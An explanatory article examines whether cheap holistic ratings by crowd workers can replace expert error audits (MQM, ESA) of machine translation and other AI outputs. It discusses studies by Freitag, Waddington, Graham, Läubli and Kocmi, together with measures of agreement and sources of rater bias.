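# Can cheap overall ratings by lay people replace expert error audits of AI outputs?

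## Holistic ratings, error audits and how they are compared

People have to judge many AI outputs, such as translations, answers to health questions and messages of comfort, because no automatic test settles whether they are good. A *holistic rating* is one overall score or preference, which the rater gives without listing errors. In an *expert audit*, trained specialists mark each error and give it a type or a severity. Researchers often collect holistic ratings from *lay raters*, people with no professional training in the subject or in assessment, whom they hire cheaply through crowd-work platforms. Specialists cost more and take longer over each output.

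Whether the cheap ratings can replace the audits depends on how closely the two agree, how agreement is measured, and what the ratings are for. Much of the vocabulary comes from machine translation, where people have argued since the 1960s about how to judge a system's output.

### One translation judged both ways

Suppose a hospital puts a German leaflet through a translation system. The leaflet tells patients to take some tablets for no longer than three days, and to see their family doctor if the symptoms persist. The system produces: "Do not take the tablets for longer than thirteen days. If the complaints persist, please visit your house doctor."

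A lay rater who reads only English finds the text clear but a little stiff and rates it 85 out of 100. A professional translator who compares it with the German original finds three errors. Under the guidelines in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), an error is minor if the style, grammar or choice of words could be better, and major if it seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or lowers its usability. Writing "thirteen" instead of "three" is therefore a major error, while "complaints" and "house doctor" are minor because the reader can still work out what they mean.

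To turn such a list into a number, the translator's employer can use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that grew out of two European Union projects between 2012 and 2018. Annotators highlight each error and pick its type and severity; they never give a score themselves. A fixed formula then adds up the penalties, in the commonest version 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one:

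$$\text{penalty} = 5 \times \text{major errors} + 1 \times \text{minor errors} = 5 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 7$$

A perfect translation scores 0, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to the lay rater's.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set the weights in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large study at Google. They fixed a minor error at 1 point, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems remained. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. A minor punctuation error counts only 0.1, and a segment (usually a sentence) too garbled for anyone to pick out single errors counts 25, which is also the worst possible score because annotators marked at most five errors per segment. The procedure doesn't measure harm to readers, so a wrong number of days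 in a medical leaflet and a bad grammatical mistake in a sports report both get 5 points.

Other researchers weigh errors differently, and the choice can matter more than one might expect. Many MQM schemes have a further level, "critical", which Freitag and colleagues dropped because they thought the line between major and critical too subjective. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) sets a critical error at 10 points. This weighting gave the most stable rankings of the four sets tried there, but the correlation was only 0.27, which is not much of an endorsement. *LQM* (2026) sets a critical error at 25 and also takes length into account:

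$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of penalties}}{\text{number of words}}\right)\right)$$

The leaflet has 19 words, so 7 penalty points give a score of 63 out of 100. If the translator rates the wrong number of days as critical, the penalties add up to 27, which is more than the number of words, and the score falls to 0. So an audit score, though it looks exact, also depends on judgments about what matters.

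### Holistic scales

In Direct Assessment (DA), raters score a translation from 0 to 100. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2015), in *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone*, worked out how to collect these scores from anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work platform. Each worker sees a machine translation in black below a human translation of the same sentence in grey, and moves a slider to show how far she agrees that the black text adequately expresses the meaning of the grey. The slider has no numbers, and she cannot go back to change a score. She doesn't need to know a foreign language because she compares the machine translation with the human one instead of the original. Graham and colleagues paid 90 US cents for a hundred of these adequacy judgments and 50 cents for a separate fluency task. They put the total cost at about 40 dollars per system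 for one language direction and one of the two questions, adequacy or fluency.

The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which uses human evaluation to rank translation systems in its shared tasks, made this kind of 0–100 rating its official measure in 2017.

A Scalar Quality Metric (SQM) is also holistic but uses a short scale with levels described in words. In the version Freitag and colleagues used, 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, 4 means most of the meaning is kept with few grammar mistakes, 2 means significant parts are missing, and 0 means nonsense. Raters may also choose the numbers in between.

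### Who judges, and how

When researchers compare a crowd's DA scores with professional translators' MQM penalties, they change both the people and the task. In the leaflet example, the lay rater may have missed "thirteen" because she had no way of knowing that the number in the German was three. Or she may have had that information and skimmed over it because nobody had asked her to look for errors. The first problem would call for a better-qualified rater, the second for a different task. Comparing her 85 with the translator's 7 doesn't show which explanation is right.

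It helps to sort studies by both variables.

| | Holistic: one overall score | Analytic: a list of errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Lay raters** | Crowd workers using DA or SQM | Non-specialists who mark errors, as in some uses of Error Span Annotation (ESA) |
| **Experts** | Professional translators using SQM; a teacher's overall mark | Professional translators using MQM; a teacher's error count |

Entries in the same column differ only in the kind of people doing the task, and entries in the same row differ only in the task. The diagonal comparison, between crowd scores and expert error lists, changes both. It is of most practical interest because it compares the cheapest option with the most expensive.

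Freitag and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of rater and task on the same translations. Crowd workers and six professional translators per language pair rated them on the SQM scale, and a separate set of six professionals marked errors under MQM. Comparing the three sets of results can show how much of a disagreement comes from the raters and how much from the task.

The table leaves out a third variable, the text against which raters check each output. For Chinese into English, the 2020 WMT crowd workers used a human translation, whereas the professionals in the Google study used the Chinese source. This alone may explain some of the difference between their judgments.

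### The dispute in translation teaching

Teachers of translation disagreed over holistic marks and error counts well before crowdsourcing. Waddington (2001), in *Different Methods of Evaluating Student Translations*, surveyed 48 European and Canadian universities and received replies from 52 teachers at 20 of them. Of these teachers, 36.5% used error analysis, 38.5% marked holistically and 23% combined the two. There was little evidence at the time to support either method over the other.

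Waddington then ran a comparison at his own university in Madrid. He took 64 second-year exam scripts, all translations into English of the same 330-word newspaper editorial, and had five teachers mark every script by several methods:

- Method A deducted 2 points for a serious error and 1 for a minor one, and gave points back for good solutions.
- Method B deducted 1 point for a mere language mistake and between 2 and 12 for a mistake that altered the meaning, depending on how much of the source text it affected.
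- Method C was holistic: the teacher placed the script on one of five described levels, with two possible marks at each.
- Method D needed no new marking. It combined B and C in the proportion 70 to 30.

At least a month passed between methods. Waddington averaged the five teachers' marks and correlated the averages, where 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The holistic marks correlated at 0.854 with Method A and 0.822 with Method B. The two error counts correlated only somewhat more strongly with each other, at 0.946.

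He also asked whether any method was more valid, meaning that it better measured the skill it was supposed to measure. He collected 17 outside indicators, including the students' language exams, their marks in other translation courses and their teachers' opinion of them, and extracted a common factor that he identified as translation competence. The four methods correlated with this factor at 0.630, 0.609, 0.578 and 0.623. Waddington had expected error analysis to be more valid than holistic marking and a combination to be more valid still, but he concluded that neither expectation held.

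This is good evidence that the task matters little under the conditions of the experiment, but those conditions were favourable. All five markers taught languages, although only two taught translation. Waddington trained them in each method and, for the holistic one, gave them sample translations to illustrate each mark from 3 to 9. Averaging over five markers reduced the effect of individual quirks. The same five people also used every method on the same scripts, so a teacher's general opinion of a script may have carried over from one marking to the next, even after a month. The experiment covers only the bottom row of the table and provides no evidence about what untrained people would have done.

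Holistic marks look less reliable without the preparation. *How Far Do We Agree on the Quality of Translation?* (Kunilovskaya, 2015) analysed a student competition in which six translators and translation teachers gave 70 entries marks out of 15, each using their own judgement. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.569; researchers commonly ask for at least 0.667. Even among the three jurors who agreed best, alpha was 0.425 for the ten weakest translations and only 0.127 for the ten strongest. It seems to be easier to agree on what is bad than on which of two good versions is better. This makes the classroom result harder to apply to AI, because the outputs that people now need to judge are mostly closer to the good end.

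Later work in teaching has not settled the dispute. Amini (2018), in *How to evaluate the TEFL students' translations*, had three raters mark 30 translations from English into Persian. Inter-rater reliability was 0.93 for error analysis, 0.88 for holistic marks and 0.97 for the 70/30 combination. This favours error analysis over holistic marking, but the margin and the sample are small. Gudoshnikov (2025), in *Student Errors in Translations of Instrumental Texts from Russian to English*, found a strong correlation between grades and weighted error scores and concluded that the two measure fundamentally the same thing. His data came from three students and one annotator, so the claim needs a larger test.

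### Measuring agreement

In Waddington's experiment, each student handed in one script, and the experiment tested whether two methods ranked the scripts in the same order. Each AI system produces many outputs, so agreement can be measured at two levels. *Item-level agreement* is how well two methods agree on the quality of individual outputs. *System-level agreement* is how well they agree on the ranking of systems, after averaging each system's scores over many outputs.

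The usual measure for rankings is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of systems and ask whether the two methods put the pair in the same order. If C is the number of pairs in the same order, D the number in opposite order and n the number of systems, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is simply the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Here are some invented results for four translation systems:

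| System | Experts' mean MQM penalty (lower is better) | Lay raters' mean score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 88 |
| Q | 2.4 | 84 |
| R | 2.5 | 83 |
| S | 4.0 | 86 |

The experts' order is P, Q, R, S and the lay raters' order is P, S, Q, R. The two groups rank four of the six pairs in the same order (P–Q, P–R, P–S and Q–R) and two in the opposite order (Q–S and R–S). Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

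*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of system pairs that both methods rank in the same order, here 4 out of 6, or 67%. Without ties, it equals (τ + 1)/2 and so carries the same information as tau, but it is easier to interpret because it shows how often the experts would agree with someone who picked the better of two systems by the lay scores. Random choices would match the experts' 50% of the time on average, which corresponds to a tau of 0.

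Both measures have two weaknesses that matter in this field. First, they count every pair equally. Swapping Q and R, which the experts separate by 0.1 points, would have lowered the lay raters' agreement with the experts as much as swapping R and S, which are 1.5 points apart. Second, comparing only a few systems gives very few pairs, so high agreement can arise by chance. Of the 24 possible orderings of four systems, four have a tau of at least 0.67 with any given ranking, so a random ordering would reach that value one time in six.

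Two evaluation methods can agree on how systems rank without agreeing on individual outputs, and vice versa. When Freitag and colleagues compared professional translators' SQM scores with professional MQM penalties, the two methods ranked the systems almost identically, but tau on individual segments was only about 0.5. Ignoring ties, this means the methods put about three in four pairs of segments in the same order. Conversely, because some sentences are much harder to translate than others, lay raters may well notice which outputs went badly wrong, and so agree with experts on individual outputs, but still misorder systems whose average quality differs only slightly.

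### Noise and bias

System-level agreement is often the higher of the two because averaging removes random error. One can think of any single rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + \text{shared bias} + \text{individual noise}$$

Noise is whatever varies haphazardly from one rating to the next, for example because a rater is tired, clicks the wrong score or has an unusual stylistic preference. It raises some scores and lowers others. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of n independent ratings has a standard deviation of 20/√n, which is 2 points for 100 ratings and half a point for 1,600. With enough ratings, cheap raters can therefore give a precise average even if they are very noisy.

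Shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction. If lay readers tend to overrate fluent text by 4 points, the average of 1,600 ratings is still 4 points too high, even though its margin of error is small. Graham and colleagues appeal to the law of large numbers to argue that, as scores accumulate, the mean "will increasingly approach the true score", provided the assessors are suitably skilled. That condition is necessary because the mean approaches the score that the average member of the crowd would give, which may differ from the true score if the crowd shares a bias.

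The standard precautions reduce noise in the ratings. Graham and colleagues rescaled each worker's scores to the same mean and spread to remove individual harshness or leniency. They also planted damaged copies of some translations, with a phrase missing, and discarded workers who did not reliably mark these down. For adequacy in Spanish-to-English translation, only 192 of 543 batches passed this filter. But the filter catches little besides carelessness, because any attentive worker can spot a missing phrase when a complete human translation is on the screen. A conscientious worker who shares the crowd's tastes will still pass.

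Freitag and colleagues found what looks like a shared bias of this kind. One of their English-to-German "systems" was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could while keeping it correct. Professional translators using the SQM scale ranked it third of ten, behind two ordinary human translations and 0.37 points above the best machine. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked it fifth, 0.07 points below the best machine. The crowd's gap is so small that noise may have decided the exact rank, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with the professionals. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check, a bias that hiring more of the same workers would not have corrected.

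Experts can also share biases, from their training or from the error weights in their scheme, so an audit can be wrong even though it is better informed than a crowd average.

### What the rating is for

How much bias and noise one can tolerate depends on the decision that the rating has to serve.

**Ranking systems.** A developer choosing the best of several systems needs only their order. Noise in the ratings averages out, and a bias that raises every system's score by the same amount doesn't change the order. Biases that favour one system over another can change it. For instance, raters who prefer fluent text may rank a fluent system above a clumsier but more accurate one. The size of the quality gap also matters. Freitag and colleagues judged professional SQM scores sufficient for a campaign like WMT, but thought that systems of nearly equal quality need the finer detail of MQM.

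**Certifying one system.** The hospital in the example instead wants to know whether its translation system is good enough to use on patients. That depends on the absolute score, so a bias of 4 points no longer cancels out. Averaging can also hide a few dangerous errors among many good outputs. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) evaluates three AI models' translations of the ancient medical writer Galen. Two passages had respectable mean quality scores of 86.7 and 89.5, yet all three models made critical errors in both. One of the evaluation's two grading schemes therefore fails any translation with a critical error, whatever its score. The evaluation used MQM, so the problem came from averaging, not from lay judgment.

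**Finding individual faults.** Item-level agreement is necessary but not sufficient for someone who has to correct outputs before they reach a reader. The relevant figures are *sensitivity*, the share of real errors that raters detect, and *specificity*, the share of error-free cases that they correctly pass. High system-level agreement is of little use here, because an average over a thousand leaflets doesn't show which ones contain errors. A low score on a single leaflet is at best a warning. A rater who gives the translation 60 instead of 85 has noticed something, but the hospital still has to find out that the number of days is wrong.

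## News translation in 2020: crowd workers against professional translators

Freitag and colleagues collected three new sets of ratings for the output of the 2020 WMT news task. Ratings from the same crowd method agreed well with the expert audit for one language pair and hardly at all for the other.

The study used 1,418 segments for English into German and 2,000 for Chinese into English. It covers ten "systems" for each language pair, including three human translators for German and two for English. WMT's original scores provide a fourth set of ratings.

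| Evaluation | Raters | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT, English–German | 115 researchers and translators | 0.47 |
| Original WMT, Chinese–English | 219 crowd workers | 0.86 |
| Crowd SQM, English–German | 276 crowd workers | 3 |
| Crowd SQM, Chinese–English | 70 crowd workers | 1 |
| Professional SQM, each pair | 6 translators | 3 |
| Professional MQM, each pair | 6 other translators | 3 |

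The WMT figures are below 1 because raters covered only some of each system's documents, and the organisers then discarded unreliable raters. In all the evaluations, raters could see the document around each segment. They worked from the source text, except for WMT's Chinese–English crowd, who compared each output with a human translation.

### Agreement on the order of systems

Freitag and colleagues treat MQM as the standard and plot how well the other methods correlate with it. One can put numbers on this by calculating Kendall's tau from the ranks they publish. Take crowd SQM for English–German. If one lists the ten translations from best to worst by MQM, their crowd ranks are 1, 2, 5, 3, 6, 7, 4, 8, 9 and 10. Four of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order (5 comes before 3 and 4, and both 6 and 7 come before 4), so

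$$\tau = \frac{41 - 4}{45} = 0.82$$

The same arithmetic gives the other values:

| Kendall's tau with MQM (own calculation) | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT scores | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Crowd SQM | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Professional SQM | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The WMT value for Chinese–English covers only nine systems because one human translation has no WMT score. For random orderings of ten systems, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so values of 0.20 or 0.29 could easily arise by chance, but 0.82 almost never would.

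The table uses WMT's official, rescaled scores. With the raw Chinese–English scores, tau is −0.50, so WMT's raters ranked three out of four pairs in the wrong order.

### Why the crowd did well in one pair and badly in the other

Part of the answer is the amount of data. Three ratings for each of 1,418 segments make about 4,250 crowd ratings per English–German system, against 2,000 per Chinese–English system. Chinese–English also needed more. In an earlier version of the paper, Freitag and colleagues estimated how many professional MQM ratings per system one would need for an expected tau of 0.9 with the full MQM results. The answer was 951 for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. So the crowd had far more ratings than professionals would have needed in one pair and only about half as many in the other. (That earlier version lists one crowd rating per segment in both pairs, so it's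 unwise to rest too much on the difference.)

The Chinese–English machines were also harder to tell apart. All eight scored between 3.89 and 4.03 on the professionals' SQM scale, whereas the seven English–German machines ranged from 3.32 to 3.95. In 12 of the 18 Chinese–English pairs that the crowd misordered, the two machines were less than 0.4 MQM points apart, so a developer who chose the worse one would lose very little quality.

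The other six are harder to excuse, because in each of them the crowd ranked a machine above a human translation that was at least 1.4 MQM points better. The crowd ranked one of the two human translations seventh, and the machine it ranked first came seventh under MQM. Its scores were so close that noise may have decided individual ranks, but noise doesn't explain why they were close. Averaged over all the systems, the crowd rated human translations only 0.05 points higher than machines on the seven-level scale, while the professionals rated them 0.34 points higher.

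One possible explanation is that crowd workers judged mostly by how well the translations read. In English–German, machine translations collected 2.1 times as many penalty points for fluency faults, such as bad grammar or spelling, as the two ordinary human translations. A rater who read only the German had a fair chance of telling them apart. In Chinese–English the ratio was just 1.1. The difference there lay mainly in accuracy, above all in mistranslated words and phrases, which a rater can't find without carefully reading the Chinese. If crowd workers judged mostly by the English, they would have seen almost no difference between people and machines, which is roughly what they reported. Freitag and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their figures better than a shortage of ratings does.

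### Generous scores and literal translations

Even in English–German, where the crowd got the order nearly right, its scores are much closer together than the professionals'. The crowd's scores range from 4.85 to 5.31 (0.46 points), while the professionals' range from 3.32 to 5.16 (1.84 points).

| English–German | Crowd SQM | Professional SQM | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
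| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd and the professionals nearly agree about the best translation but differ by 1.5 points about the worst. The crowd seems to have overlooked more faults where there were more to find, rather than being more generous by a fixed amount. This does little damage to rankings as long as there are enough ratings to detect small differences. It is a serious problem for certification, because the crowd rated every system comfortably above 4, the level at which most of the meaning survives, while the professionals rated every machine below it.

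The crowd ranked the paraphrased human translation below the best machine, and WMT's original raters ranked it even lower, last of ten. It accounts for 7 of the 16 pairs that WMT's English–German ranking orders differently from MQM. Without it, tau would rise from 0.29 to 0.50. WMT's raters were researchers and translators, so crowd workers may not be the only ones who prefer literal translations.

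The paraphrase deserved some of its lower marks, because rewording as freely as possible introduced errors. The MQM annotators gave it about twice as many penalty points for major errors as the weaker of the two ordinary human translations, though still fewer than any machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that MQM discourages annotators from penalizing wording merely because it is unexpected, since they have to justify a deduction by marking the words at fault.

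### Expertise or task?

When professionals replace crowd workers on the same SQM scale, tau with MQM rises from 0.82 to 0.96 in English–German and from 0.20 to 0.98 in Chinese–English. Professionals' SQM ratings already rank the systems almost the same way MQM does, so having professionals list errors changes the ranking very little. For ranking systems, who the raters were mattered much more than whether they listed errors.

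This comparison has some flaws. The professionals gave three ratings per segment in both language pairs, and each of them rated all ten versions of the same documents, which cancels out much of the effect of a rater's personal harshness. Freitag and colleagues also chose the MQM weights partly because they reproduced the professional SQM ranking, so the two were bound to agree to some extent.

The circularity probably matters little. Ranking the systems by major errors alone removes the need to choose how much minor errors count. For English–German, this ranking matches the professional SQM order exactly. For Chinese–English, it differs from the MQM order only by swapping two systems that the professionals had tied.

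The task matters more on individual segments, where tau between professional SQM and MQM was only about 0.5. Some of the disagreement is noise, since two professionals giving SQM scores to the same segment often disagreed. Some presumably reflects a real difference between the methods, because a translator who picks one number has to decide on the spot how much a wrong name matters compared with a clumsy phrase, while the MQM formula uses fixed weights. Either way, a single overall score from a professional does not reliably predict what an audit would find in that segment.

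Crowd SQM and professional SQM cost about the same, and MQM cost three times as much. Having professional translators give overall ratings instead of listing errors therefore saved most of the money, and replacing them with crowd workers brought little or no further saving.

### The low WMT scores

WMT's English–German raters were researchers and translators, although the paper's abstract describes the WMT ranking as "established by the WMT crowd workers". Their low agreement with MQM is therefore not further evidence against crowd workers, whose ranking on the SQM scale agreed with MQM much more. The WMT raters left only about 670 usable ratings per system on average, and they rated different documents for different systems, so a system's score could rise or fall depending on which documents were chosen. Better-qualified raters can't make up for having so few ratings or for the differences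 between documents.

In Chinese–English, the reference text may partly explain why crowd workers rated the human translation low, but it can't be the whole explanation. WMT's raters compared each translation with the reference, so a second human translator who words things differently will look worse than a machine that happens to stay close to it. Their scores put the human translation last of nine. The SQM crowd saw the Chinese source instead and still ranked the same translation below five machines.

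### MQM as the standard of truth

All these taus measure agreement with MQM, which Freitag and colleagues call a "platinum standard". They argue that any overall score implicitly depends on noticing errors, so an explicit list of errors must contain what is needed to judge a translation. The assumption is reasonable, but they don't test it. If a text can be good or bad in ways that no list of errors captures, a rater who disagrees with MQM may be right.

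MQM's exact ranking is also unstable. When Freitag and colleagues resampled their data, the ten systems kept the same order in 39% of cases for English–German and 28% for Chinese–English. Most of the reversals must involve near-ties, such as the two Chinese–English machine systems with penalties of 5.19 and 5.20. The gap between human and machine translations is much larger, and statistically significant in both language pairs.

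Automatic metrics, programs that score a translation without a human rater, offer a partial independent check on both sets of ratings. When Freitag and colleagues compared only machine systems, the metrics submitted to WMT agreed better with MQM than with WMT's human scores. The average tau was 0.64 against 0.44 for English–German, and 0.44 against 0.31 for Chinese–English, which suggests that MQM contains less noise. But when they added the human translations, the averages for MQM fell to 0.12 and 0.16, below those for WMT, because the metrics, like the crowd, underrated human translators. Most metrics reward similarity to a reference translation, so they may share the crowd's bias and can't be used to decide whether the crowd or the professionals rated human translations correctly.

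### The dispute over human parity

The same disagreement had arisen two years earlier over a more consequential claim than a ranking. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system matched professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations of a test set. Following the best practice of the time, they had bilingual crowd workers rate single sentences from 0 to 100.

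This kind of definition rewards weak evaluations, because fewer ratings and noisier raters make it easier to find no significant difference. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) examined how much evidence the Microsoft team had. The team reported more than 1,800 judgments per system, but many were repeat ratings of the same sentences. Only 181 sentences were distinct, and about half of those had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test. That left 92 sentences originally written in Chinese, with nine ratings each. Nine ratings give a good estimate of how raters see one sentence, but they can't show how the system would do on others.

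On those 92 sentences, the human translation scored 67.1 and the Microsoft system 64.3. On the sentences originally written in English, the system led by 73.8 to 70.0. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text and is easier for a machine to translate back into its original language. In older WMT data, Graham, Haddow and Koehn found that such text raised the scores of almost all systems, by 1.65 points on average for Russian–English and by 18 for English–Latvian, but mostly did not change their ranking. A claim of parity is much more vulnerable to this effect than an ordinary ranking is, because it depends on a narrow gap between people and machines.

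In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) tested whether the choice of raters had mattered too. Two professional translators and three language technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese ranked the human translation, Microsoft's output and Google's. On 299 sentences originally written in Chinese, the professionals clearly preferred the human translation to Microsoft's. A statistical model that turns rankings into scores gave the human translation 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20. The researchers' rankings gave scores of 1.32 and 0.94, and the difference was not significant. The professionals also agreed more with each other, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13 for the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both values are low, and five raters are too few to say much about professionals or amateurs in general.

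But even professional translators' judgments depended on how much text they saw. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between the human and the Microsoft translation, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles. When asked which better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, they chose the machine translation in 50% of cases and the human one in 41% for single sentences, a difference that could be chance. For whole articles, they chose the machine translation in 37% of cases and the human one in 52%, a significant preference.

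Inconsistent naming is hard to notice when raters see only one sentence at a time. In one article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences.

Raters who saw only the English preferred the human version even for single sentences, and by a wider margin than raters who also saw the Chinese source. This surprised Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, because fluency was thought to be the machines' strength. They suggest that most of the raters who saw the source were native speakers of Chinese, and may have rated a version more generously if it followed the Chinese closely. If so, professionals can also prefer literal translations.

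One fair objection is that the critics expected the human to win. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk state openly that they assumed human translation was still better and wanted to know which evaluation would show it. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) combines the two groups' experiments and adds an error count, which doesn't depend on preferences. A bilingual annotator checked 150 sentences without knowing who had produced which version, and found at least one error in 81 of the human translator's sentences and 118 of the machine's. The annotator was a co-author of the paper, and nobody repeated the count.

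The 2020 paper also includes a second professional translation, which an agency had edited heavily to make the English smoother. It had errors in 103 of the 150 sentences and left out much more of the content. When this translation was the comparison, professional translators no longer rated the human version significantly above the machine's for accuracy, even on whole articles. So whether a machine reaches "parity" may depend on which professional's translation it is compared with, whatever the method of evaluation.

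Freitag and colleagues could build on this earlier work. Their crowd workers could see the whole document and the original source text, yet they still saw hardly any difference between human and machine translations in Chinese–English. The 2020 result therefore can't be explained by a lack of context, which may have misled the raters in 2018.

### What became of the case for filtered crowds

The Mechanical Turk study by Graham and colleagues had seemed to settle the question in favour of crowd workers. They repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation for Spanish and English with crowd workers who had passed the test with damaged translations, and these workers ranked the systems in much the same order. With equal numbers of judgments for Spanish–English, the crowd's scores showed a significant difference between 70% of the pairs of systems, compared with 20% in the original evaluation.

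These results conflict with those of 2020 less than they appear to. The 2012 ranking that the crowd reproduced came largely from machine translation researchers who had said which of several outputs they preferred. No professional translator had audited the errors, so the experiment showed that filtered crowd workers could stand in for researchers, which is easier than standing in for professional translators. Finding more significant differences is a sign of reliability, but a crowd with a consistent bias would find them too.

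The systems' scores were also closer together in 2020. In the 2012 material, the crowd's mean scores for how well the twelve Spanish–English systems conveyed the meaning ranged from 42.6 to 65.7 out of 100. WMT's raw scores for the eight Chinese–English machine translation systems in the 2020 study ranged from 76.5 to 78.0. The comparison is rough because different people scored different texts, and Freitag and colleagues had picked mostly top systems. Still, a method that can rank systems spread over 23 points can be useless for ranking systems within 1.5 points of each other.

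Better filtering of raters would probably not have fixed the crowd's ratings. WMT already removed untrustworthy raters in 2020, and its Chinese–English scores still had a rank correlation (tau) of zero with MQM.

### Changes at WMT

In 2019, before it changed its raters, WMT began using only source texts originally written in the source language and letting raters see the surrounding document. Both changes were among the five recommendations Läubli and colleagues made in their 2020 paper. An English–Czech system that had beaten the human translation under the 2018 rules was rated significantly worse than the human translation under the new ones.

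The recommendations also included using professional translators as raters, but in 2020 WMT still relied on crowd workers to rate translations into English, for budget reasons. Its later method, Error Span Annotation, also changes the task by having raters mark the errors they see before they give a score.

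## Non-specialist raters who mark errors before giving a score

An organiser who can't afford specialists might get more useful ratings from cheaper raters by asking them to mark errors before giving a score. Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines MQM's error marking with Direct Assessment's 0–100 score. It leaves out error types, the part of MQM that needs special training.

### Marking first, scoring second

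An ESA rater sees the source text beside the translation, with the rest of the document around it. She highlights each faulty word or phrase and grades it minor or major. If the translation leaves something out, she highlights the word "missing", which the interface adds to the end of every segment. After marking the errors, she scores the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, with her marks still on the screen. The slider's labels range from no meaning preserved at 0, to most of the meaning preserved at 66, to perfect meaning and grammar at 100.

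Raters must correctly complete a tutorial on the scale before they can start work. In one exercise, the German sentence means that a dog ran outside. The translation "The dog walked outside" gets a minor error mark and a score of 80, while "The dog stayed inside" gets a major error mark and a 20. In another exercise, the translation sounds unnatural but contains no error, and raters learn to mark nothing and score it about 70.

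A rater who has marked "thirteen" in the hospital leaflet as a major error is unlikely to then give the translation a score of 85. Tom Kocmi, Vilém Zouhar and their colleagues, who developed the method in *Error Span Annotation*, call this effect priming. It would help little if the rater reads only English, because they couldn't check the translation against the original.

### Agreement with an expert audit

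Kocmi's team tested the method on English–German translations from WMT's 2023 campaign. They used 207 segments from each of 12 machine translation systems and one human translation. Eight bilingual annotators rated these with ESA, and ten translators from a different agency repeated the ratings. Ten professionals with MQM experience did a new error audit. All 28 were native speakers of German. The team judged the results against an MQM audit that other professionals had done for WMT in 2023.

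The 13 translations form 78 pairs. ESA put 74 of them (94.9%) in the same order as the reference audit, a tau of about 0.90. The new MQM audit also reached 94.9%. So the ESA raters agreed with the MQM professionals behind the reference audit as well as a second group of MQM professionals did, even though using an MQM audit as the reference, if anything, favours the second group. With only 78 pairs, the experiment couldn't have detected a small difference between the methods.

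WMT's own holistic scores from 2023, which were DA scores on a scale with SQM's level descriptions added, matched the reference audit clearly less well. The audit put the human translation significantly above every machine, but the holistic scores put it in the second group. Kocmi's team suspect that raters who only give a score react more strongly to errors in fluency and style, which made up 60% of the errors the auditors found in the human translation.

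The experiment can't establish that marking errors caused ESA's better result, because the holistic scores came from a separate campaign and nobody asked the ESA raters to score translations without marking them first. The translators in this study might have done as well without marking anything, as the professionals did in 2020.

On individual segments, none of the methods came close to the reference audit:

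| Method | Kendall's tau with the reference audit, by segment |
|---|---|
| DA with SQM descriptions | 0.209 |
| ESA, bilingual annotators: score | 0.227 |
| ESA, bilingual annotators: marks only | 0.170 |
| ESA, translators: score | 0.250 |
| ESA, translators: marks only | 0.236 |
| New MQM audit | 0.189 |

Kocmi's team calculated the "marks only" result by applying the MQM formula to the raters' error marks and ignoring their scores. The ESA scores did best by a small margin, and the plain holistic scores agreed with the reference audit slightly better than the new expert audit did.

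Kocmi's team also claim that ESA is more consistent than MQM, but their results are mixed. When the same people repeated their work two months later, ESA had the higher Pearson correlation between old and new scores (0.403 against 0.189) but the lower tau (0.149 against 0.207), contrary to the paper's statement that ESA was ahead on every measure. Two ESA groups agreed with each other more than two MQM groups did, but the MQM groups had used different interfaces.

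### Why the score beat the marks

ESA also ranked the systems less accurately when Kocmi's team used the marks alone. The team attributed this to the raters having less practice at finding errors than the MQM professionals. This explains the poor marks, but not why the same raters' scores were better.

This is probably partly because most segments had no marks. The bilingual annotators averaged 0.45 marks per segment, so at least 55% of segments had none. The formula treats all of these as perfect, while a rater can give 100 to one and 70 to another that is merely stiff. The translators averaged one mark per segment, and the table shows that they lost much less when the formula replaced their scores.

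Raters also notice errors they don't mark. To check that raters were paying attention, Kocmi's team replaced a few words in some translations with random ones, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score than the intact one in 86% of cases, but marked the damage in only 56%. The MQM professionals marked it in 76%.

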